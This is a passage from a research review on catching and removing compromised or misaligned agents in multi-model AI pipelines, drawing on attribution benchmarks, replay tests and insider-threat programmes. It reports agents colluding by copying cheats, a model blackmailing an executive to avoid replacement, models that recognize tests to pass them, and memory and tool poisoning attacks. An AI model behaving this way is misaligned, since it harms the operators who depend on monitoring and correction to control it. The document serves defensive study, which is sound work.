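| Governance | Independent observers and staff rotation | Separate the people who run the coder from those who set alarm thresholds, and rotate checkers | Too many interactions for people to review |

Sanctions have some experimental support, but mostly for programs that learn from rewards. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. As the penalty rose, collusion fell almost to zero. A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn from a penalty in this way, so for the shop's reviewer a threatened sanction is just another sentence in its instructions. In the closest test, Vaid told agents, in a note about the audit,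 that their teammate had been caught and penalized. The note reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which is far from deterring it.

Leniency works by making the members of a cartel distrust one another. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, while other members paid. Banerjee proposes a version of leniency for pricing programs. The operator guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price, in case the others retaliate with their own cuts. Every seller then has a reason to cut first, so the cartel collapses, and in theory the operator never has to pay.

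A reviewer in the shop earns no income, so it is unclear what immunity would be worth to it. A simpler idea, giving honest members an easy way to report, has better support. Vaid's early warnings sharply reduced cheating, the DeepMind whistleblowers had no power to act, and some of OpenAI's agents saw no way to reach a human. The shop could give every member a tool that sends a report straight to a person and pauses the release. The shop would have to verify those reports, because a bad coder could use the tool to accuse an honest reviewer.

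Changes to the pipeline's design are attractive because they don't depend on a member's motives. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat never gets the label that encourages copying. Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing models from different developers, and cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which larger and more varied groups of language-model agents colluded less. But a rule against communication works only if it is enforced, and OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents but failed to do so.

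Secrecy between members also has a drawback, because shared test logs help to expose a false report. The shop could let every checker read the logs but have each submit its verdict before seeing the others'.

### Coordination or coincidence?

The main objection to all of these measures is that it is hard to tell whether models are coordinating or just behaving alike. Idowu and colleagues point out that shared training data, similar designs or a common environment can make independent agents act alike. If three reviewers approve the same back door, they may have colluded, or they may share a blind spot. Punishing them for collusion would be pointless if they hadn't colluded, and strict rules against similar behavior could discourage legitimate teamwork.

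An operator can investigate by removing the connection between the members and running the task again. Yang and colleagues recommend checking whether the effect then disappears, shrinks or stays the same. The operator must choose carefully what to remove. In the pricing game, closing the private channel left the prices matched, but the agents could still see the public board. If their prices stayed equally high after Anthropic hid the board as well, similar reasoning would be a much more likely explanation than coordination during the game.

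The shop could run a similar test on its reviewer by planting 100 faults in code and showing it each file twice, in separate sessions, once under the coder's name and once under a stranger's. If the reviewer missed the same 10 faults both times, it would probably have a blind spot. If it missed 30 under the coder's name and 10 under the stranger's, the name would be affecting its judgment. The test could miss favoritism if the reviewer recognized the coder's style without the name. If the reviewer approved almost everything because the shop rated it by the number of released changes, it would miss nearly all 100 faults under either name, and the shop would discover the cause only by changing how it rates its reviewers.

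## After an alarm, how is the responsible model found and the damage undone?

Suppose the shop learns that a page on its website shows customers' orders to anyone who opens it. The deployer released the page because the reviewer had approved the code, and the reviewer approved it because it matched the planner's task list. The coder had left out the login check because the planner wrote in the list that the page didn't need one. The planner wrote that after reading a false note in its own memory.

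Replacing the deployer would change nothing, even though it did the harm. The planner made the first mistake, and a new one would probably repeat it after reading the same note. The shop has to trace the harm back to the note and then find everything else the note affected.

Mistakes often surface late like this. In *MAADBENCH*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents solve escape-room puzzles in which each step depended on earlier ones, so that software could mark every step right or wrong. Errors in reading a clue often led to later errors, many of which appeared in the last step of a puzzle. The errors that started a chain were among the hardest for detectors to find. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of the wrong steps were in puzzles that the team still solved, so finding a mistake in the log doesn't necessarily identify the cause of a failure.

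### Following the harm back through the log

The simplest method is to give a language model the full log and ask which step caused the failure. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, and hold the member that made it responsible. In the shop, a more careful reviewer would also have prevented the release, but the planner is responsible because its mistake came first.

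People don't always agree on the decisive error. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding runs, which averaged 120.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes a more structured approach by tracing which outputs fed into which steps. It links each tool request to its result and each assignment to the work that followed. A language model adds a link wherever one step uses information from another. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and how later steps handled them, and picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

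In one of their examples, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared on both of two top-ten lists. One agent fetched a table at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. The table included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the agent that fetched it was not at fault and the error occurred at step 16. The pipeline's operator can check every step this way, by asking whether the agent's output was reasonable given what it had received.

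*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following handoffs and recurring details such as numbers and identifiers. The model reading the log is given the connected steps in detail and a short overview of the rest. On long runs, this took about 22,000 tokens per run, compared with about 53,000 for reading the whole log at once.

A link shows that information passed from one step to another, but not that it made a difference. Yang and colleagues therefore want controlled replay as well. They found that only one of 20 security evaluations that recorded full runs reported the links explicitly, in a graph of which events depended on which.

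### Replaying the run with a clean copy

To replay the run, the shop restores everything to its state just before the planner started and repeats the request on an isolated copy of the website. Because models' outputs vary, it does this ten times with the original planner and ten times with a clean copy of the planner. The page lacks its login check in 8 of the ten runs with the original planner and 1 of the ten with the clean copy.

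If the replacement made no difference, a drop at least this large would happen by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. A drop from 8 to 5 would happen about 17% of the time. The true failure rates are still very uncertain. The original planner's could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the clean copy's from 0.3% to 45%.

So something about the original planner probably contributes to the failure. The result doesn't show what, because the clean copy may differ in its memory as well as its model. It also says nothing about the planner's intentions, and it doesn't prove that the other four members are sound. The shop can learn more by changing one thing at a time. It might get these results:

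| What the shop changes | Failures in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| The planner's model and memory | 1 |
| The planner's memory only | 1 |
| The planner's model only | 8 |
| The reviewer's instructions, to require a login check | 1 |

These results suggest that the memory was the source, so the shop can keep the planner's model. Replay has to be read alongside the log because, as the last row shows, better instructions for the reviewer prevent the harm just as well, although the reviewer wasn't the source.

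Replay can also wrongly clear a member that contributed to the failure. If the planner and the coder would each leave out the login check on their own, replacing only one of them leaves the failure rate at 8 in 10. Replacing members in pairs can catch this, but testing every pair among five members takes another 100 runs, at ten per pair. Ten replays can also miss a member that misbehaves only occasionally.

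Researchers use replay to create labels and to test explanations. *AgenTracer* labels failed runs by replaying them with changes and by planting faults in them. *Dittany* (2026) describes an earlier system, DoVer, that changes a suspected step and reruns the task.

### Is the right model answering?

If the failures had stopped only when the shop changed the planner's model, the cause could be altered weights, a goal learned in training or a swapped model. The shop can check for a swap by comparing the service's answers with those of a trusted copy, such as one it runs itself from open weights with the right fingerprint. The service and the copy need the same instructions and randomness settings.

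The shop needs many answers from each. Suppose it asks both of them to name a color 100 times:

| Answer | Trusted copy | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 60 | 35 |
| Red | 25 | 25 |
| Green | 15 | 40 |

A chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the six counts, where the expected count is the average of the two columns. The total here is 17.9. If both sets of answers came from the same model, a total this large would occur about once in 8,000 tests.

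Longer answers are rarely identical, so the shop would instead measure whether answers from the same source are more similar to one another than to answers from the other source. It would then shuffle the answers between the two sources many times, measuring the gap in similarity after each shuffle, to see how large a gap chance can produce. It should also combine its prompts into one test, because running a separate test for each prompt would make a false alarm more likely.

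A difference from the trusted copy doesn't prove an attack, because the provider may have compressed the model to save money, added hidden instructions or released an update. A model that matches may still have a dormant trigger. A dishonest provider could also send recognizable test questions to the right model and everything else to another, so the shop should make its test prompts look like normal work. Without a trusted copy, the shop has to compare the model's answers with ones it saved earlier.

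### How often does the log point to the right member?

Much of the work on attribution builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and step. Models were poor at attribution at first, and *AgenTracer* reported accuracy generally below 10% for the best reasoning models of its time.

The table compares one of the original methods, reading the whole log at once, with results from 2026. One of the newer methods is *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small classifier on failures with known causes. LongRCA contains much longer runs, TraceElephant contains failures that arose naturally, and *Who&When Pro* contains planted errors.

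| Failed runs | Method | Right member | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (184) | Whole log at once, with GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When (184) | DeFA, with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When (184) | CoLFA, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA (1,140, averaging 156 steps) | CoLFA, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| TraceElephant (218) | RecordRoute | – | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro (6,257 text runs) | RecordRoute | 85.1% | 88.5% |

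Results on Who&When have improved, but an operator who removed whichever member DeFA named would still remove the wrong one more than a quarter of the time. In the CoLFA test on Who&When, the model also received the correct answer to each task, which an operator might not have.

The scores on Who&When Pro need more caution. Its developers replay a successful run exactly up to some point, then plant one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep only the runs that then fail, which makes the labels unusually trustworthy. But planting the error seems to leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that reads one step's reasoning at a time, so it can't compare a step with earlier ones. In the two agent systems that record reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs. GPT-4.1, reading the whole log, found it in 59%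 of runs in the second system.

In that system, the agent's recorded reasoning stops right after the planted error, so picking the last step with reasoning locates the error in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. On another benchmark, a word-based classifier found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones.

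RecordRoute also works from patterns of words and characters, and it may benefit from similar traces. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent systems missing from its training data, it found the right step in 49.0% of runs, slightly below the 49.4% they would have got by always choosing the last step. The 24% and 27% in the table are probably a better guide to a long run in the shop, though they don't account for a member that writes misleading explanations to shift the blame.

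The log can still provide a shortlist of steps. On 126 natural failures of about nine steps each, RecordRoute ranked the faulty step first 37% of the time and in its top three 78% of the time, compared with 35% for a random ranking. The shop could then replay the run with each of the three steps corrected. Luo and colleagues say they haven't tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA identifies would make the runs succeed.

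### Scoring each member's influence

When members reach a decision by discussion, an operator can estimate how much each one contributed to it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, begin at the end. Each member scores +1 in the final round if its answer matches the group's and −1 if it doesn't. A separate language model then judges how each recipient reacted to each message: +1 for using it, 0 for ignoring it and −1 for contradicting it. Working back one round at a time,

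sender's score = average over recipients of (reaction × recipient's score in the next round).

The method averages each member's scores over all rounds, then calculates the mean distance between that average and each of the other members' averages. It flags any member whose mean distance is 1.5 or more and deletes that member's messages.

Suppose five members discuss a question for three rounds, each messaging all the others, and one argues for a wrong answer. It could persuade nobody, or it could persuade three members after the first round while one honest member still disagrees.

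| Member | Score if nobody is persuaded | Distance | Score if three are persuaded | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bad member | −1 | 2.0 | +1 | 1.0 |
| Each of the three | +1 | 0.5 | +0.33 | 0.5 |
| The holdout | +1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

The method correctly flags the bad member when its attack fails. When the attack succeeds, the formula flags the only member that was right.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the method identified malicious agents with over 90% accuracy across five kinds of attack and added less than 10% to the running time. In a group of five GPT-4o agents, an attack lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 88.4% to 76.3%, and deleting the flagged agents' messages raised it to 85.4%. The groups usually reached the right answer even under attack, which suits the formula. The shop's planner is a harder case because it persuaded everyone.

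### Separating the source from its victims

Some defenses distinguish the original bad member from the members it misled, which *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls infected. In the paper's tests, compared with treating both groups, stopping only the attackers raised the attack success rate by 11% for memory attacks and 30% for tool attacks.

INFA-Guard's graph neural network gives each member two probabilities, one of being an attacker and one of being infected. It bases them on the member's latest reply, how that reply differs from the previous one, and the average of its replies so far. It also uses the fact that an infected member must have received a message from an attacker or another infected member. If a member looks infected but its neighbors all look sound, the system either clears the member or rates its neighbors as more likely to be compromised. It then replaces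 attackers with a copy of the member least likely to be an attacker, and a language model removes malicious content from the infected members' replies.

With GPT-4o-mini agents, INFA-Guard cut the share of agents misled by tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1%, and the share misled by memory attacks from 38.3% to 6.1%. Replacing a compromised agent with a copy of a sound one works when all the agents do the same job, as they did here, but in the shop, a copy of the tester can't replace the planner.

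*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the harm further back, to what misled the first member. It records every member's messages, memory and tool results in each round. A quick scorer flags suspicious points in this record, and a trained inspector model follows the connections from them to find the harm's likely path. The system then judges whether each point on the path is harmful and, if so, whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the memory or the member itself. A harmful point with no harmful point before it counts as a source. PropGuard repairs the source, for example by cleaning the memory, and reruns only the steps that depended on it.

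In the shop, PropGuard would ideally correct the planner's note, then rerun the planner, coder, tester and reviewer in order. The table shows the share of members misled in Yan and colleagues' tests when members worked in a chain, the arrangement closest to the shop's.

| Defense | Misleading instructions | Tool attacks | Memory attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 44.0% | 29.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 26.7% | 26.7% | 11.3% |
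| INFA-Guard | 29.7% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| PropGuard | 16.0% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

INFA-Guard's 20.0% for tool attacks is far above the 2.1% its own paper reported for randomly connected groups, so it's possible that neither figure will hold for a new pipeline. The researchers trained both systems on simulated attacks with a known source.

### Isolate, replace or correct?

Isolating a suspect is quick and needs no diagnosis. In Wu and colleagues' results, it did little harm to a discussion among five similar agents. It does much more harm when other agents need the suspect's work. In the AcMAS experiments, correcting a suspect's activations preserved nearly all of the group's accuracy, while isolating suspects did not. INFA-Guard also relies on repair. Without its replacement and correction step, attack success rose to 12.9%, and groups resisted the attack or answered correctly in only 86.5% of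 cases, the largest loss from removing any one component.

| Response | Effect on the shop's work | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the planner | New work stops, because no other member writes task lists | The coder still has the old list |
| Replace the planner | Work resumes once the new planner has the background it needs | The new planner loads the same memory or has the same altered weights |
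| Correct the planner's memory and output | The current run continues after some steps repeat | The bad goal is in the planner's weights |

The shop can combine these approaches. It could halt releases as soon as the alarm sounds, use replay to find out whether the memory or the model is at fault, and then correct or replace the planner. *Dittany* covers restarting. It compares the results a task still needs with those the pipeline has already accepted, so that sound work can stay and repaired work reaches the members waiting for it.

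### What removal leaves behind

As Yang and colleagues put it, "containment is not recovery". The false note has had effects that no longer depend on the planner:

| What remains | Why it outlasts the planner | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own note that order pages need no login | The reviewer will read it in later runs | Delete it, along with any notes based on it |
| The released page | It runs on the live servers without any model | Restore the last sound version |
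| An access token that the coder saved in a file | It works for anyone who has the file | Cancel it and issue a new one |
| Permission the planner gave the coder to read customers' orders | The system still honors it | Withdraw it and have a person decide whether to grant it again |
| A helper agent that the coder started | It has its own copy of the instructions | Stop it and check what it produced |

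The shop can make these repairs only if it has a record of where each note, file and permission came from. Without one, it could restore everything to the day before the false note appeared, but it would lose all the honest work since then.

There is little evidence on how well such cleanups work. Of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 kept the same members from start to finish, so they provide little information about removing a member's access partway through.

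The shop also has to check that the repair worked, since a week without problems doesn't show that it did. It can repeat the original request on the isolated copy of the website, using the repaired memories and permissions. If ten runs in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. It takes about 30 successes in a row to bring that limit below 10%.

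## What do insider-threat programmes teach?

Organizations were looking for bad members of trusted teams long before anyone built a pipeline of models. An insider is someone who can do harm with access an organization legitimately gave them, such as a bank manager who can open the vault. In their *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), of Carnegie Mellon University, also count people who cause harm by accident and former staff who once had access. The shop's deployer fits the description because it needs credentials for the live servers to do its job, and those credentials let it do the most damage.

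### How a US government program works

A 2011 executive order required US agencies with classified information to set up insider-threat programs. A 2012 White House memorandum then required them to monitor activity on classified networks, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019). Agencies must now meet 26 minimum standards.

The US government used to investigate people before they started work and then again at long intervals. It is replacing the repeat investigations with continuous vetting, which Defense One (2025) describes as automated reviews of a person's actions. Continuous vetting covers roughly four million people with security clearances. By the end of June 2026, the main vetting agency had retired almost all periodic reinvestigations, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly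 Progress Report* (2026). The Council nevertheless rates progress on managing risk as "Poor", because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Its indicators for that goal measure how many people agencies have enrolled (78% so far), not how many bad insiders the vetting catches. The agency's backlog of investigations rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter, partly because staff had to follow up on alerts from continuous vetting.

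Once people have access, agencies monitor how they use it. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) requires software on classified networks that can record keystrokes, screens, the full content of emails and chats, and copies of files. Analysts set triggers that raise an alert when someone's activity matches a worrying pattern. Employees sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring, but only a few people know what the triggers are. The Task Force advises against sharing them even with the IT staff who install the software, because so many of them have privileged access.

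A central team, usually called a hub, then combines the alerts with records from personnel, security, counterintelligence and law enforcement. A personnel file can provide an innocent explanation for a suspicious event. For example, an analyst who suddenly opens hundreds of unfamiliar files may just have changed jobs.

The response depends on how serious the concern is. The hub first checks whether an alert is valid. If the alert is valid and the concern passes a set threshold, investigators open a preliminary inquiry and may refer the case to the FBI. Lesser matters can go to a personnel office or an employee assistance program. The Task Force recommends that whoever handles a case report the outcome to the hub, so that the hub can improve its triggers. Some programs have supervisors, colleagues or outsiders review the monitoring analysts' work.

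Much of this resembles the shop's central checker, with its logs and staged alarms. The shop could copy the hub's use of personnel records by giving its checker an up-to-date list of each member's task and permissions.

### Warning signs that nobody acted on

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from armies, banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear sites. In several cases, people had noticed the danger well in advance.

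The clearest example is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and supervisors. An FBI-led task force in San Diego also had emails between him and a suspected foreign terrorist.

Several ordinary problems protected him. Removing an officer took a lot of time and effort, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. Some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. His colleagues at the Walter Reed hospital knew that he would soon transfer to Fort Hood and become someone else's responsibility.

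The Army kept detailed files on him, but only locally, and it destroyed such files whenever an officer moved on. The evaluations that went with him from post to post contained only yes-or-no answers and an overall rating, and all were positive. When the Washington task force looked into the emails, it read only those evaluations and concluded that he was doing research. It didn't interview him or speak to his colleagues. The San Diego and Washington offices each believed that the other was still monitoring his messages.

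The shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the tester writes doubts about the coder's work in its session notes but sends the reviewer only the word "passed". If the shop deletes the notes when the session ends, every later member gets a clean record. Keeping the notes takes few resources and would let a central checker find that the tester had recorded similar doubts in ten runs.

At the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, guards ignored an alarm because they had heard too many false ones. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several sensors, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to check them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard hammering before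 dawn and assumed it was construction work. The protesters were outsiders, but the same failure can happen with any detector, because people on duty may stop responding to alarms at a false-alarm rate that looked acceptable in a test.

The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open the vault together. In 2004, thieves took the families of two managers hostage, forced the men to help, and left with £26 million. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him.) The rule was a sensible safeguard as long as the two managers were unlikely to be compromised at the same time, but one gang put pressure on both. A single web page could similarly compromise both the shop's coder and its reviewer if they both read it.

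Bunn and Sagan's study gives other reasons not to trust checkers too much. In one database, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, and about 10% of the crimes were conspiracies. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

### What the case data show

The cases suggest that organizations should pay more attention to warning signs. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of IT sabotage in which supervisors or coworkers had been worried about 97% of the insiders before the attack. In 92% of cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute.

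The 97% is a kind of recall, so it doesn't show how many harmless employees also worried their coworkers. If 5% of them did, and 1 employee in 10,000 were a saboteur, only about 1 in 500 of the employees who caused concern would be a saboteur. After an attack, the signs also seem much clearer than they were at the time.

Gardner and colleagues have the same difficulty with a larger collection, the more than 3,000 insider incidents that Carnegie Mellon researchers have gathered since 2001. Every incident ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so the collection is unusually solid evidence of what insiders have done. But it leaves out insiders who were never caught, and it has no comparison group of honest employees.

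| Most common stressors | Incidents | Most common concerning behaviors | Incidents | Most common kinds of sabotage | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 375 | Went to work for a competitor | 89 | Changing critical data | 135 |
| Resignation | 245 | Disgruntled | 57 | Deleting critical data | 91 |
| Change of position | 55 | Suspicious foreign travel | 55 | Denial-of-service attack | 79 |
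| Merger or acquisition | 43 | Financial conflict of interest | 53 | Inserting malicious code | 42 |
| New financial problems | 33 | Theft of physical property | 50 | Social engineering | 35 |

Only the kinds of sabotage in this collection apply easily to a pipeline. A coding model can change data, delete it or insert malicious code, but warning signs such as suspicious foreign travel don't apply to it. The collection is therefore more useful for deciding what to protect than for working out which model to suspect.

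Insiders can also stay hidden for a long time. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined fraud in US financial services. Its 67 insider cases typically went unnoticed for nearly 32 months, according to Dark Reading's *Insider Financial Fraud Largely Unsophisticated, But Costly* (2012). Carnegie Mellon University's *Managing The Insider Threat* (2013) reported that the average employee had worked for their employer for more than five years before the fraud began, and that those who stole slowly did more damage and escaped detection for longer.

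The true average is probably longer than 32 months, since the sample excludes undiscovered frauds. If the shop ran its pipeline 100 times a day and took 32 months to notice a bad coder, the coder would have worked on about 97,000 runs.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Screening people for rare offenses has the same base-rate problem as monitoring a pipeline, where most alarms are false. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 with 10 spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test, which measures responses such as heart rate during questioning. The Council assumed an accuracy index (equivalent to AUROC) of 0.90, which it considered better than real polygraph screening could achieve.

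| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the sensitive threshold, investigators would have to find 8 spies among 1,606 suspects. The strict threshold would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly but miss 8 of the 10 spies. Passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% of employees correctly.

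The Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. It said that if agencies used them at all, a failed test should lead to an investigation and never directly to punishment. The Council also warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. A follow-up that caught 90% of the spies among the 1,606 suspects and wrongly flagged 1% of the loyal staff would leave about 7 spies and 16 loyal employees. Models are easier to retest than people, so an operator may be able to build such a test for them.

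### Which safeguards work for models?

Safeguards that limit what a member can do should transfer best to multi-model pipelines, because they don't depend on why the member becomes a threat. Safeguards that rely on a person's history or fears need more adjustment.

| Safeguard | With employees | In the shop's pipeline | Main difficulty with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Nobody can complete a risky task alone | The coder writes the code, and only the deployer can release it | All five members may run on the same bad model |
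| Least privilege | People get only the access their job requires | The coder gets the files for one task, and its access ends with the run | Some tasks require sensitive files |
| Two-person approval | Two people must agree | Two checkers must approve each release | The same text or training can mislead both |
| Protected logs | Staff can't edit records of their own actions | Software outside the pipeline writes the log | The log may not show why a member acted |
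| Background checks | Investigators examine a person's past | The shop checks the weights, their source and past test results | A clean model can still receive a bad instruction or memory |
| Attention to stress | Supervisors look for debt, grievances or a crisis | The shop looks for impossible tasks and conflicting instructions | Nobody knows how well these predict harm |
| Deterrence | People fear losing their job or going to prison | The shop warns members that it monitors them | The warning may have little effect or help a bad member hide |

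Separation of duties can fail to separate anything when all the models in a pipeline share the same weights. Five people who split a job have separate histories and loyalties, but five copies of one model may in effect be a single employee doing the whole job.

Least privilege may work better with models than with people. Employees tend to accumulate access as they change roles, and they resent having to ask for it every time. Software can give the coding model new permissions for each run and cancel them minutes later.

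Protected logs matter because insiders can learn how an organization investigates them. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst who spied for Russia, checked the bureau's database to see whether he was under investigation. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about the defenses need especially close monitoring. In the shop, no member, including the reviewer, should be able to read the alarm thresholds or edit the log.

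Background checks are weak evidence even for people. Bunn and Sagan note that many insiders showed no sign of being untrustworthy until long after they were hired, and the average fraudster's five honest years fit that pattern. A check on a model's weights doesn't go out of date in the same way, because the weights normally stay the same after release. But the check doesn't cover the model's context, which changes with every run. The shop therefore needs continuous vetting of each member's new memories, instructions and tools.

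Deterrence transfers least well to models. The Council thought polygraph programs might deter spies and prompt confessions if people believed the test worked, but a model has no career or freedom to lose. When Vaid told agents that an audit had caught and penalized a teammate for cheating, most still copied the cheat. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, telling members about a monitor made the monitor less effective.

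### Copying and retesting a suspect

Unlike an investigator dealing with an employee, the shop can make a thousand copies of its coder and offer each one the equivalent of a bribe in a replayed run, without alerting the original or interrupting its work.

Repetition helps most with rare misconduct, which takes more tests to measure than anyone could run on an employee. If the coder misbehaves in 1 run out of 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 1,000 tests find no misconduct, the true rate in that situation is probably below 0.3%.

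But the figure applies only to the situations the shop tested, and only if the coder behaves the same way when it isn't in a test. Y-12 had this problem with its human guard force, which until 2003 received scores of "outstanding" in mock attacks and earned $2.2 million in bonuses. Investigators later found that managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. A coder that recognizes a test could give the shop the same false confidence, even if the shop ran the test 3,000 times.

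Copying also makes a bad model more dangerous than a bad employee. A corrupt bank manager works at one branch, whereas altered weights could affect every pipeline that uses the model. The organisation running those pipelines would have to replace all its copies at once.

### Giving the model another way out

Insider-threat specialists also try to stop people from reaching the point of doing harm. Gardner and colleagues recommend that employers deal with problems at work early and use positive incentives. *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) tested whether a similar approach would work for AI agents.

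Gomez used a blackmail scenario that Anthropic had designed. An AI agent with access to a company's email learns that the company is about to replace it and that an executive is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Replacement is roughly a model's equivalent of termination, the most common stressor in the Carnegie Mellon data.

Gomez drew on two ideas about human offenders: that they reach a harmful act through a series of stages, often after some kind of stress, and that changing a situation can prevent a crime without changing the person. The experiment covered 10 models and 66,600 samples. The most important control was a channel, run by someone outside the agent's chain of command, through which the agent could raise an urgent concern. Using it guaranteed a pause and an independent review.

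| Controls | Average blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Reporting channel | 1.2% |
| Reporting channel and compliance bulletins by email | 0.85% |

A drop from 38.7% to 1.2% is very large for such a simple change, and it strengthens the case for giving every model in the shop's pipeline a direct way to reach a person. But 1.2% is still 12 cases of blackmail in every 1,000 runs, so the shop would also need safeguards that block the harmful action itself.

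All this evidence comes from variations on one scenario with one main kind of harm. The channel also offered the agent something it had reason to want, a pause that would delay its replacement. A coder following an attacker's instructions has no use for a pause, and neither does one with a hidden goal it can pursue undisturbed. Gomez measured how often agents chose to do harm, so the results don't show whether the controls would help anyone identify a bad agent.

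Stress didn't explain every case of harm, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 sometimes used the affair as leverage even when nobody had threatened to replace them and their goals didn't conflict with the company's.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which introduced the scenario, compared such a model to a trusted coworker who suddenly begins to work against their employer. Anthropic described its scenarios as artificial and knew of no such case in real use at the time.

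### Should models count as insiders?

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should treat models in sensitive roles as insiders. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behavior, and the fourth is at the AI Policy Network.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk from a model acting as an insider is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by a person. In their argument, an insider is someone who has authorized access and takes actions that could damage national security, intentionally or not. Models now have such access, since the US military runs them on classified networks and more than 1.3 million people have used its GenAI.mil platform. In experiments, models have also leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to get around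 oversight.

Most existing policies define an insider as a person or as personnel, so they may not cover models at all. Pistillo and colleagues therefore think a model could be a greater risk than an employee, because an employee at least works under an established program. They recommend three measures:

- testing each model under adversarial conditions that match its intended use
- monitoring it continuously, and blocking and reporting harmful actions
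- adding controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring

They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviors would cost a model its access.

The gap in coverage may be narrower than this suggests, because the Task Force's definition of a user includes a system process acting on behalf of an individual. An agency could reasonably conclude that its activity monitoring already applies to an AI agent, even if its vetting rules don't.

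Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model's behavior in a test may not carry over to real use. "Functionally indistinguishable" also describes the harm better than the search for its source. A leaked file does the same damage whether a person or a model leaked it, but finding a human leaker may involve interviews and bank records, while finding a bad model may involve replays and fingerprints of its weights. An agency that simply added models to its existing program would have the right goal, but many of its tools wouldn't work on models.

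Specialists in personnel security also have doubts about the human tools. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer raise some in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defense and security think tank RUSI. They agree that the definition of an insider works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They suggest dividing the safeguards into those applied before an organization trusts a model, those that continue afterwards, and the management that supports both. But they describe personnel security as a set of customs, many with little solid evidence behind them. Practitioners already struggle to identify reliable signs that a person is becoming a threat, and Martin and Mercer think it is even harder to know what the early signs would be in an AI system.

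They also predict that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, because AIs can take in more information and are better at recognizing patterns. That is plausible for a model the shop can only observe from outside, but less certain for one it can copy, replay and examine internally.

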